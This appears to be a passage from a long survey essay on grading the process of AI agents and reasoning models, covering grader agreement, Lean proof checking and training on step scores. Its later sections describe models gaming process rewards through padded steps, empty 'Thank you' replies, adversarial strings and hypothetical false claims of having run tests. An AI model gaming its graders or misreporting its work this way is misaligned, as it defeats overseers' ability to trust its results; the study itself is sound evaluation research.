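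| 6 | Gave the correct answer | 0.940 |

The process score is the average, 0.662. A trial passes only if this score is at least 0.60 and the score for the result is at least 0.75. One more detour like turn 3 would have lowered the average to 0.58, and the agent would have failed even with a perfect answer. That seems harsh for a search task, because a page can look promising until the agent opens it. The score may therefore penalise bad luck as well as bad judgement.

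To validate the model's scores, Wu and colleagues compared them with the average scores of three experts, who graded 50 turns with the same rubrics. The overall kappa was 0.851. They also had four models grade the same logs, and the average correlation between graders' scores was 0.81.

### FinTrace: nine measures of a whole trajectory

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades the trajectory as a whole. Its benchmark has 800 financial questions, which models answer using 247 data tools. Each question has a reference trajectory, which a frontier model produced and experts reviewed.

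A program computes three of the nine measures:

- tool-calling F1, which compares the tools used with those in the reference
- step efficiency, the number of turns in the reference divided by the number the model took, up to a maximum of 1
- redundancy, the share of calls that are not exact duplicates.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates the other six from 1 to 5, with a separate prompt for each. These six are the relevance of the tool calls, their logical order, the use of retrieved information, progress in each turn, the correctness of the final answer and its overall quality. The overall score is the average of all nine once they are converted to a common scale.

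The computed measures are reproducible, but two of them, step efficiency and redundancy, reward inactivity. Qwen-3.5-9B got perfect scores on both because it hardly did anything. Its tool-calling F1 was 0.109, and it came last of 13 models with an overall score of 0.412. By my calculation, a model that made one irrelevant call and gave up would still score about 0.36. It would get 1 for step efficiency, 1 for redundancy, 0 for its choice of tool, and the lowest rating on each of the other six measures, which converts to 0.2.

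Tool-calling F1 can also penalize valid alternatives, like a marking scheme that lists only one route. Suppose the reference calculates a company's return on equity from its income statement and balance sheet. An agent that looks up the ratio directly has no tool in common with the reference, so it scores 0. The model grader is more flexible because its instructions for judging logical order allow any sensible strategy.

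For validation, six annotators scored a sample of trajectories on three of the rated measures, with 30 trajectories for each measure. They worked in pairs, and each pair scored one model's work.

### Agreement by kind of criterion

The table compares some of the criteria in the three projects:

| Project | Criterion | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcBench | Repeated step | 0.77 | – |
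| ProcBench | Overlooked tool | 0.47 | – |
| ClawTrack | Goal alignment | – | 0.872 |
| ClawTrack | Result verification | – | 0.829 |
| FinTrace | Logical order | 0.979 | 0.857 |
| FinTrace | Relevance of tool calls | 0.709 | 0.631 |
| FinTrace | Final answer quality | 0.567 | 0.720 |

The projects use different scales and coefficients, so the figures are best compared within a project. Even within FinTrace, agreement between people is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, while agreement between the model and people is measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

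In ProcBench, people agreed most about defects they could point to in the log, such as two identical calls, and least about what the agent should have done instead, such as using a tool it had ignored. In ClawTrack, agreement was lowest for verification. Wu and colleagues suggest that judging whether an agent checked its work enough is more subjective than judging whether it pursued the goal. That is plausible, but with only 50 turns the difference could be due to chance.

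FinTrace reports nearly perfect agreement (0.979) between its two annotators on logical order. That figure looks too high, because their average scores differed by 0.2 points for every model.

### Matching the average of people who disagree

On final answer quality, FinTrace's model grader agreed with the experts' consensus (0.720) more than the experts agreed with each other (0.567). The consensus is the average of two experts' scores, and an average can be easier to match than either person. Suppose expert A cares most about completeness and expert B about exact figures:

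| Answer | Expert A | Expert B | Average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, but with a wrong figure | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact, but leaves out half the question | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The model's grade matches the experts' average both times but never matches either expert's own grade. When both experts consider an answer excellent or useless, the model can match both, so its overall agreement with the average may be high.

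Averaging also cancels some random error. If the coefficients behaved like correlations and the experts' errors were independent and equally large, a third expert of the same quality would have a coefficient of about 0.64 with the average of the first two. Averaging alone could therefore explain about half of the gap between 0.567 and 0.720.

High agreement with the average doesn't make the criterion well defined. FinTrace's instructions for final answer quality list accuracy, completeness, clarity and presentation, but don't say how much each one counts. If someone who shares B's priorities replaced A, the averages in the example would become 2 and 4. The model's scores would then be wrong, even though the answers and instructions hadn't changed. The same caution applies to ClawTrack's 0.851, which also measures agreement with an average.

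Cao and colleagues recommend using final answer quality to rank models rather than as an absolute score. But their human scores give only weak support for a ranking, because each annotator scored only one model. One annotator gave GPT-5.4 an average of 2.40, while another gave the lower-ranked Qwen3.5-397B an average of 2.90. Different pairings of annotators and models might have reversed the order.

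### Checking one criterion in a long log

A yes-or-no question about a specific requirement avoids much of this trouble. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models can answer such questions correctly, using 843 criteria for coding logs and 1,615 for research reports. The logs average about 49,000 tokens, and the evidence may be spread over many tool calls.

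Each grader's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it recognises that a criterion is met and how often it recognises that one isn't. The best grader for coding logs, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, and the best for research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%. Two groups of human annotators averaged 90.5% and 94.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.81).

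These results apply only to criteria that people could settle. The human annotators had instructions to flag an item for clarification, rather than guess, if the criterion was ambiguous or the evidence didn't allow a reproducible decision. Peng and colleagues had also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a requirement to use the most up-to-date information when nothing fixed the date. The model graders had to answer yes or no every time, so the study doesn't show whether they would notice that a question has no clear answer.

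Even an accurate grader can produce many false alarms when most criteria are met. In the coding logs, 698 of the 843 criteria were met. A grader that correctly judged 89.4% of the met criteria and 89.4% of the unmet ones would wrongly fail about 74 and rightly fail about 130, so more than a third of its "fail" verdicts would be wrong. Every model tested became less accurate on the coding logs when one prompt contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten percentage points.

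Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, checked a newer grader on everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the 12 models tested, judged each criterion separately. It could call a criterion ambiguous, in which case the run didn't pass. People then judged 290 of the same decisions without knowing the grader's verdicts, and 278 of these produced a usable human label:

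| | People: met | People: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 186 | 12 |
| Grader: not met | 16 | 64 |

People agreed with 89.9% of the grades, with a kappa of 0.75. They confirmed 94% of the passes but only 80% of the fails. For safety criteria, they confirmed 10 of 17 fails, but 17 cases are too few for a firm estimate.

As in SWE Atlas, a task passes only if it meets every criterion. In a separate check, the grader judged 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole submissions, so the accuracy of the final verdicts is unknown.

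The safety criteria revealed problems that a check for correctness would miss. Of 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 failed at least one safety criterion. However, the grader inspects the final files in 86 of the 90 tasks it grades, so it could miss a harmful action that left no trace there.

Graders are less reliable when they read a log in isolated pieces. Jang and colleagues compared a model that judged each screenshot of a phone agent's work separately with one that judged the whole trajectory. Agreement with human graders (kappa) was between 0.51 and 0.61 for separate screenshots and 0.77 for whole trajectories. The screenshot method credited a criterion if any single screenshot seemed to meet it, so one misjudged screenshot was enough to give false credit. ClawTrack's grader also scores one turn at a time, but it can refer to the earlier conversation.

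### Working code without a test

Suppose the agent repairing the calendar program takes three turns to open the file, change the leap-year rule and report that the bug is fixed. The change happens to be right, but the agent never runs the project's tests.

An outcome check runs the finished program, gets the right number of days and passes it. The log also contains none of the 11 defects on ProcBench's list, because the agent repeated nothing, used every result and finished quickly, and the list doesn't include a missing test.

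ClawTrack's rubric does lower the score for the omission. Suppose the agent gets full marks for everything except verification, where it gets 0.5 in the first two turns, as in most of the fish-bag log, and 0 in the last. The three turns then score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, averaging 0.87. If the agent had run the tests in an extra turn and reported the result, the last two turns could each have scored 1, raising the average to 0.95.

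| Grading method | Skips the test | Runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Pass | Pass |
| ProcBench's defect list | No defects | No defects |
| ClawTrack's turn rubric | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Both averages are far above the threshold of 0.60. Wu and colleagues gave verification a weight of only 0.2 because many turns have nothing to verify, so an agent that never checks its work but is otherwise perfect still scores 0.8. Even if the agent falsely claimed to have run the tests and the grader gave its last turn 0, the average would be exactly 0.60, which is enough to pass.

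A developer could add a yes-or-no criterion: "The agent ran the project's tests after its last edit." A grader could usually check this in the log. But the criterion would fail an agent that skipped the tests after only correcting a spelling mistake in a comment, and it would pass one that ran the tests and ignored an error. Someone still has to decide how much testing is enough for a given change.

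How much the skipped test should lower the grade depends on what the grade is for. The omission makes no difference to a developer who only wants this bug fixed, but it matters to one deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised, because the agent might have reported a wrong fix in the same way.

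## What machines can check exactly

A program can tell from a log whether an agent ran its tests after the last edit, so nobody has to train graders for that question or measure how well they agree. Process grading would need no judgement if everything that makes a path good could be checked this way, as much of it can be in mathematics.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It counts a theorem as proved only if its *kernel*, a small program that applies a fixed set of rules, accepts the proof. The kernel treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying this function to a proof of A gives a proof of B. If the writer supplies a proof of C instead, the kernel rejects the step, however similar A and C look to a reader. A vague appeal to standard arguments also fails, because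 it contains nothing the kernel can check.

In Lean, a theorem may use only results that the kernel has already accepted. The solver who proved lemma A from lemma B and lemma B from lemma A got full marks under a rubric of separate items, but Lean would reject whichever lemma came first.

Proof writers usually leave routine details to *tactics*, small programs that search for the missing steps, and language models can write the rest. Nobody has to trust the tactics or the models, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

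The kernel itself can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in such bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug unless someone asked it to, though some people worried that agents might do this instead of proving the theorem.

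With enough time and memory, the kernel accepts or rejects any file, and the result doesn't depend on who runs it. The result also tracks whether a theorem follows from the axioms, which mathematicians care about. The kernel therefore meets all three requirements for a mechanical rule: coverage, determinacy and validity.

### Miranda's case against grading written proofs

In June 2026, Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argued that benchmarks for grading written proofs measure the wrong thing. His argument has four steps:

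1. People use model graders because nobody can audit a long argument line by line, but Lean can do this once the argument is formal.
2. Translation is the obstacle, but only the theorem's statement needs a faithful translation. Given the statement, an agent can search for a formal proof, which Miranda considers the easier part.
3. The kernel's verdict is not another model's opinion. Several model graders can agree and all be wrong, whereas the kernel's rules don't come from training.
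4. That leaves one job for a judge, which is to decide whether the formal statement is the theorem that people meant.

He therefore criticises QEDBench, which compares model graders with experts on university proofs, for measuring something Lean does automatically. He prefers VeriBench, which tests whether an agent can write a formal theorem that covers everything it should. As of June, he thought agents mostly could not do this.

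The judge must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem, which can be harder than it looks. The 2025 USAMO problem about polynomials assumes that, for *some* *k* smaller than the degree *n*, every real factor of degree *k* has a zero coefficient. If a translator writes "for *every* *k* smaller than *n*" instead, the assumption also covers *k* = 0 whenever *n* is at least 1. Factors of degree 0 are nonzero constants, which have no zero coefficient, so no polynomial satisfies the assumption. Any conclusion then follows, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. That proof would be valid for the formal theorem but wouldn't solve the Olympiad problem.

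### Two versions of one proof

The best evidence for Miranda's view came five months later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any panel of referees to read.

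The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The certificate rests on four criteria:

- The formal statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported proof.
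- The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's.
- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Only the choice of statement required mathematical judgement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis well over a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. The statement is only a few lines long, but a reviewer has to know the subject to check it. For example, it excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is infinite, because a function in Lean must have a value at every point.

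The other checks involved no such judgement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel, written in Rust, checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had already repeated the checks on the long version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he finished checking the shorter version a day after its release and found no errors.

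The checkers therefore give both versions the same verdict, although one is more than 200 times as long as the other. A grader who prefers shorter proofs would want to score them differently, and a program can help with part of that. Lean files show which results each proof uses, so volunteers tried to shorten the original by deleting everything the final theorems didn't rely on. According to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, this would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

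Sernau and Claude removed more than 99% of the original proof's code. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original proof used most of its code, so most of the code was relevant in a strict sense, but proving the theorem required very little of it.

The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, either. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude far outpaced him. The kernel would have accepted the same file if a person had written every line or a program had produced it by chance.

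A valid proof also doesn't have to explain anything to a reader. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said no human understood this proof of the Riemann hypothesis yet. Explaining it has become a separate project. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein has set out the main argument in 15 steps, and that two longer accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Grading these explanations again means grading mathematics written in ordinary language.

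### Unfinished proofs, translation and other fields

Miranda's argument works well when a proof is complete and the question is whether the theorem is true. Process graders often have to judge something else, such as whether a particular solver's steps were right.

The three-line solution to 17 × 24 reached 408 through two cancelling mistakes. If someone translates only the statement 17 × 24 = 408, Lean can prove it by calculation, but that doesn't check the solver's lines. A process grader should reject both 17 × 4 = 78 and 340 + 78 = 408, and Lean does so if someone translates each line.

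In a long proof, translating every line faithfully is much harder. An agent that turns the text into Lean may quietly repair a gap, making the flawed original appear to pass. It may also fail to translate a sound step because Mathlib lacks the background. Someone therefore has to judge at every step whether the formal version matches the written one, a question Miranda raises only for the theorem.

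A program can list the gaps in an unfinished proof exactly, but their number doesn't show how much work remains. In Lean, a writer can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the software reports which theorems depend on it. One file might derive the Riemann hypothesis from a single unproved lemma that is just as hard, while another contains all the difficult mathematics and leaves 50 textbook facts unproved. Counting gaps would rank the first file far ahead, even though it is worthless. Weighing the gaps would require a measure of progress, which no program can compute exactly for every theorem.

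Partial credit also requires a judgment about how much a partial result is worth. For the USAMO attempt that proves only the case *k* = 2, Lean could confirm that the argument is correct, but the author of the marking scheme would still have to decide whether it deserves 0, 1, 2 or 3 points.

The work of translation is a weaker objection than it used to be. Miranda notes that QEDBench didn't take the formal route because of the cost of annotation, and the Riemann proof shows how large the job can be. IT之家 reports that only 6.6% of the original code belongs to the final argument, while the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them new to Lean's library. But Claude wrote all the code for the shorter version, which builds in one or two hours on a 12-core computer that already has Mathlib, compared with 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine for the original.

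Making translation easier doesn't help with an "appropriate differential diagnosis" or a "persuasive essay", because neither has a formal statement for a judge to approve. Doctors could define the first as a fixed list of conditions, as in the study of 29 teaching cases, and a program could then compare lists. But doctors would then disagree about what belongs on the list and how much a missing condition matters. Miranda confines his claim to proofs that someone can formalise, so these fields limit how far his argument applies but don't contradict it.

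### Engineering problems with computed steps

Some subjects lie between these extremes. Engineering has no equivalent of Lean for a whole solution, but its derivations are full of numbers that a program can check. *EngTrace* uses 150 templates, each a short program that draws realistic values, computes every quantity in a reference solution and writes the question. One template attaches a mass to two springs. Suppose it draws a mass of 20 kg and springs with stiffnesses of 3,000 and 6,000 N/m, connected in series:

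combined stiffness = (3,000 × 6,000) / (3,000 + 6,000) = 2,000 N/m

natural frequency = √(2,000 / 20) = 10 rad/s

The values 2,000 and 10 are the milestones. A program searches the solver's response for each one, allowing a 0.5% difference and a change of units. It ignores the order of the steps and the names of the quantities, so a coincidental match also counts. A separate program recomputes every calculation it can parse. It flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the correct value to five decimals is 0.95263, but it accepts 0.9526.

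A solver can also use flexibility, the inverse of stiffness. The flexibilities of the two springs add up to 1/3,000 + 1/6,000 = 0.0005, and the frequency is 1/√(20 × 0.0005) = 10. The number 2,000 never appears. In such cases a model grader classifies the milestone as reached in another form, missed or not needed, and only the first earns credit. Depending on the solver, between 11% and 24% of milestones go to this grader.

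To test the checks, engineering experts labelled every step in 300 responses from five models. They found 178 wrong steps behind correct final answers, and 175 of these were calculation slips. That is encouraging for mechanical grading, because arithmetic checks are designed to catch such slips. In the main evaluation of 11 models, experts reviewed 189 of the arithmetic check's flags in correct answers and confirmed 171 as real slips. By contrast, the best process reward model tested on the labelled responses was wrong in three out of four of the flags it raised in correct answers.

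However, a check can miss most errors even if its flags are usually right. Together, the arithmetic check and a model grader that read the remaining steps found only 36% of the wrong steps in the labelled responses that reached correct answers. The arithmetic check skips symbolic working and anything else it can't parse.

Exact checks also can't detect a misstated rule when the calculation is correct. A solver might write that the stiffnesses of springs in series add, then use the correct formula and get the right answer. The researchers planted 60 misstatements of this kind, and the exact checks caught none. Four model graders each recognised at most about a third.

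*EngTrace* still depends on experts' judgement, but they exercise most of it before any solver starts. Three experts had to approve each template, and in the first round a majority rejected 15 of the 147 templates that a panel of models had passed. Once approved, a template can generate many problems with almost no further work, each with exact intermediate values. People judge the specification and a program applies it, much as in Miranda's proposal. The approach works only for problems whose reference solution someone can program, and it measures how many of that solution's steps a response states, which is not quite the same as how sound the response is.

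### Tests, final states and rules for logs

Software developers have long used another exact check, the *test*, which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For the calendar program that gave February 2100 a 29th day, a developer might test the years 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2100. An agent could pass all four tests by adding a special case for 2100, but February 2200 would still have 29 days. Testing 400 consecutive years would catch this, because the pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years. Even that would show only what the finished program does, not whether the agent found the fault by reasoning or by trial and error.

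A *state check* compares the files or records that an agent leaves behind with the expected ones. It suits tasks with many acceptable routes, since the order of the agent's actions makes no difference. But it misses actions that leave no trace in those records, such as deleting a folder and then restoring it, or reading a private message that the agent didn't need. The agent that deleted the right to-do items without asking for confirmation would also pass. Developers can catch more by checking more records, such as the outbox as well as the to-do list, but they also have to list every acceptable final state.

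A program can check the path itself by applying rules to the log. Suppose an agent may delete items only after the user confirms. The program reads the events in order and fails the agent if a deletion comes before any confirmation. Everyone who runs it on the same log gets the same result.

This rule works only if the log records confirmations and deletions as separate events. If the user replies "fine, but keep the last one", someone has to interpret the answer. If the agent runs a script that deletes the items, the log may show only the name of the script. A confirmation button would solve the first problem, and recording every file operation would solve the second. Both remedies change the agent's working environment rather than the grading rule. Lean likewise requires mathematicians to write their proofs in a form that a program can check.

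Originality is harder to check this way. A program can search known papers for matching phrases, and it might have found the labels that ProofCouncil reused from a published proof in First Proof without citing it. But it couldn't reliably detect the same idea in new notation, or in a paper missing from its collection. The kernel also accepts a valid proof whether or not it was copied.

The table sets out how far exact checks go for six properties of a path:

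| Property | Can a program check it exactly? | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Yes, for a formal proof | Whether the formal version matches the intended theorem and the written steps |
| Arithmetic | Yes, for calculations the program can parse | Whether the solver chose the right calculation and stated the right rule |
| Permitted actions | Yes, if the rules refer to events in a complete log | What a vague rule or an ambiguous reply means |
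| Relevance | In part: whether a formal proof uses a step | Whether the step was needed, or a failed search was reasonable |
| Originality | No, though a program can find matching text | Whether the idea is new, and whom the solver should credit |
| Economy | In part: length, running time and number of actions | Whether a much simpler route was available, and whether brevity made the work harder to follow |

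## What happens when models are trained on process scores

Most process grades contain some error, because no program can check everything that makes a path good. These errors make measurements of a model less accurate, and if developers train the model on the grades, it can learn to take paths that the program grades incorrectly.

### How training finds the faults in a rule

In the usual method, reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a grader scores them. The training program then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. Over hundreds of updates, any habit that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it improves the solution. This can happen without the model knowing the rule or intending to cheat.

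A step scorer that gives high scores to plausible-sounding steps may still be useful for choosing among solutions from a model that never trained on its scores, because that model's plausible steps are more often correct. Training on these scores weakens this link, since a false step that sounds right is rewarded as much as a true one. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* warned in 2025 that models can raise step scores with wordy but empty steps.

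*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes models trained only on the scores of process reward models. Their scores became nearly perfect while their accuracy stagnated, and about 43% of the rise in scores came from changes in style. The researchers also searched for 100-token strings that would inflate the scores, and found some that raised the scores of flawed reasoning above 0.9.

The way developers combine step scores also affects what a model learns. These invented solutions show how:

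| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| The same, with five harmless restatements | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and five more at 0.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Sound, but the scorer misjudges step 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Vague throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, padding nearly triples it. Using the lowest step score instead removes that gain, but one wrong score then puts a sound solution below a vague one. It also favours short solutions, because each extra step is another chance for a scoring error. If a scorer wrongly marks down one good step in 50, a sound solution with 30 steps has a 45% chance of having at least one step wrongly marked down.

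### Sum against minimum in practice

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules in training. Their method, PURE, gives the worst step's score to every step up to that one, and nothing to later steps. They trained a scorer on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems.

Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. The scorer had given high scores to opening steps that restated the problem and planned the work, and negative scores to faulty calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

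With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The results below come from the best saved version of each model:

| Training signal | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores only, minimum | 49.3 |
| Step scores, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The advantage of step scores over final answers is doubtful here. The five results listed for step scores average 48.3, but the printed average is 49.3. Most of the further gain from adding answer checks comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The model did learn faster with step scores, needing only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on another benchmark.

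Using the minimum step score delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. Around update 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to give irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you", or empty ones. The scorer reads from left to right, so its scores for these openings couldn't take into account that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step scores alone.

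Answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented it in the main experiment, but they don't catch repetitive responses that end in correct answers. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, it began to write long responses of this kind, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from responses that a program identified as repetitive didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

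Scorers also differ in which irrelevant changes affect their grades. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five scorers on 4,687 pieces of reasoning, altering each in ways that should not change its grade. Two were most sensitive to extra steps, and two others to changes of position. These alterations were simple and fixed in advance, whereas a model in training can keep adjusting its output until it finds a change that raises its score.

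### QED-Nano: learning proofs from a marking scheme

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Olympiad proofs. It first imitated proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters. It then practised on problems with marking schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro, making 16 attempts at each. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, marked each attempt from 0 to 7. Training used only this total mark, so a correct step in a bad proof received no separate credit.

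The table gives the results as percentages. The first two benchmarks consist of proofs, and the third has problems with final answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After practice with marking schemes | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| The same, combining many attempts at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

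Practice with the schemes added 11.6 points on ProofBench but only 0.5 on IMO-ProofBench, where nearly all the improvement came from imitation. The schemes used in training follow ProofBench's format, so part of the larger gain may come from learning what earns points under such schemes. Learning this can't explain the 10-point gain on final answers, which suggests that the model also became better at mathematics.

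Qu and colleagues print two versions of the grader's rule for unfamiliar methods. Both keep ProofGrader's instruction to match such a method's steps to checkpoints. For leaving out a checkpoint that the method doesn't need, they wrote "do not auto-penalize" in the ordinary version, but the strict version has "auto-penalize for omitting a rubric step". The missing "not" appears deliberate, because they describe the strict prompt as rejecting solutions that deviate from the rubric. They also appear to have trained with this prompt, since they used it in tests to choose the final grader.

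Qu and colleagues had reason to prefer the strict prompt. On 438 solutions marked by people, its average error was 1.21 points, against 1.43 for the ordinary prompt. Uniformly harsher grading can't explain the improvement, because they subtracted each problem's average mark before comparing. In ProofBench, by contrast, literal instructions may have helped weak graders only by making them harsher.

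But the strict rule could teach a model to avoid new methods. Suppose half of its attempts prove a theorem by the listed route and earn 7, while the other half use a valid unlisted route and earn 5 because they miss a checkpoint. The average is 6, so training makes the listed route more common, even though every proof is correct. Qu and colleagues report that QED-Nano tends to rely on heavy computation rather than structural insight. They think current reinforcement learning encourages this, but they didn't train a second model with the ordinary prompt, so the effect of the strict rule is unknown.

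### Step-wise Rubric Rewards

A single score for a whole solution gives its bad steps the same reward as its good ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often the steps and the final answer differed in correctness in 1,000 solutions by an eight-billion-parameter model. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% were right in solutions with wrong answers.

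Their method assigns each rubric item to a step:

1. The solver numbers its steps, and a model grader decides which items the solution meets and which step each item belongs to.
2. Items for expected reasoning or unusual insight add to that step's score, and items for known mistakes subtract from it.
3. The program compares each step's score with those of steps with the same number in the solver's other attempts at the problem.
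4. It adds the result to the ordinary reward for a right answer, but only for the text of that step.

Suppose four of eight attempts earn 0.2 at step 2 and the other four earn nothing. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the program gives step 2 a value of +1 in the first four attempts and −1 in the others. If all eight earn 0.2, the value is 0, because the item doesn't distinguish between them. But the program matches steps by number, so if one solver sets up an equation in step 1 and another does so in step 2, the program compares different kinds of work.

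Xie and colleagues compared the grader with human annotators on 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. The grader and the annotators agreed on whether the solution met the item 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.76). When both assigned an item to a particular step, they chose the same step only 80.7% of the time. The grader chose the same step 99.7% of the time when it graded a solution again, so random variation in its grading explains very little of this disagreement. An item such as "uses the parity of the sum" may apply to the step that introduces the idea or to the step that uses it, and the definition of a step doesn't specify which should get the credit.

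The method still improved results on six maths benchmarks:

| Training signal | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Final answers (DAPO) | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| One rubric-based score per solution | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Step-wise rubric scores | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Training on final answers alone would have produced most of the improvement. Assigning the rubric items to steps, instead of giving the solution a single score, added 3.57 points for the smaller model and 2.75 for the larger one. The smaller model still scored 71.00 when the grader was replaced with one of only four billion parameters.

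Training on a single rubric score also changed the smaller model's style. The average response on a 2025 contest contained 25.4 phrases of self-correction, up from 0.9 before training, and many responses kept revising until they reached the length limit. Xie and colleagues think the model learned that visible checking earns credit. Step-wise scores reduced the average to 14.8 phrases.

The comparison between attempts was essential. Without it, items that every attempt met still earned a reward, and the model learned to put all its reasoning into one enormous step that received all the credit. Its average fell to 56.76. A grader can also raise a solution's score by merging steps.

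### Do models need step scores at all?

DeepSeek's developers trained R1 on final answers after finding steps hard to define and step scores easy to exploit. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) supports the idea that final outcomes can be enough in theory. It proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

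Their construction starts with a set of trajectories for which only the total reward is known. A program searches a class of possible step-scoring rules for the one whose sums best match those totals. It then uses this rule to fill in the missing step scores, and any method that needs step scores can proceed as usual. The error in the estimated value of a way of solving problems is at most a constant times:

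*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × ln(*M*/*δ*) / *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of trajectories, *M* the number of candidate rules and *δ* the probability that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage and is large if the new way of solving problems often takes steps that are rare in the data.

The theorem assumes that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards, that the true rule is among the candidates, and that the trajectories come from one fixed solver. In reinforcement learning, however, the solver changes with every update.

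"Up to polynomial factors" also allows large differences. If *H* grows from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes, keeping the bound the same takes 1,000 times as many trajectories. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be much lower.

Coverage is also a problem for language models. In chess, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so data about one game can help with another. A language model's position is normally the whole text so far, which only one sequence of choices can produce. If the new solver is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, it is about a million times as likely to write the complete solution, and *C* is at least that large. Guarantees for learning from step scores usually depend on *C* too, so the comparison between the two methods still holds, but neither guarantee is very useful when *C* is this large.

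*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues for step scores because an outcome doesn't show which of *n* steps went wrong. Under its assumptions, outcome labels require about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as step scores, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. This is consistent with the result from Jia and colleagues, which allows for polynomial factors, because *n*/ln *n* grows more slowly than *n*. But a factor of 20 still matters to a developer who pays for every trajectory.

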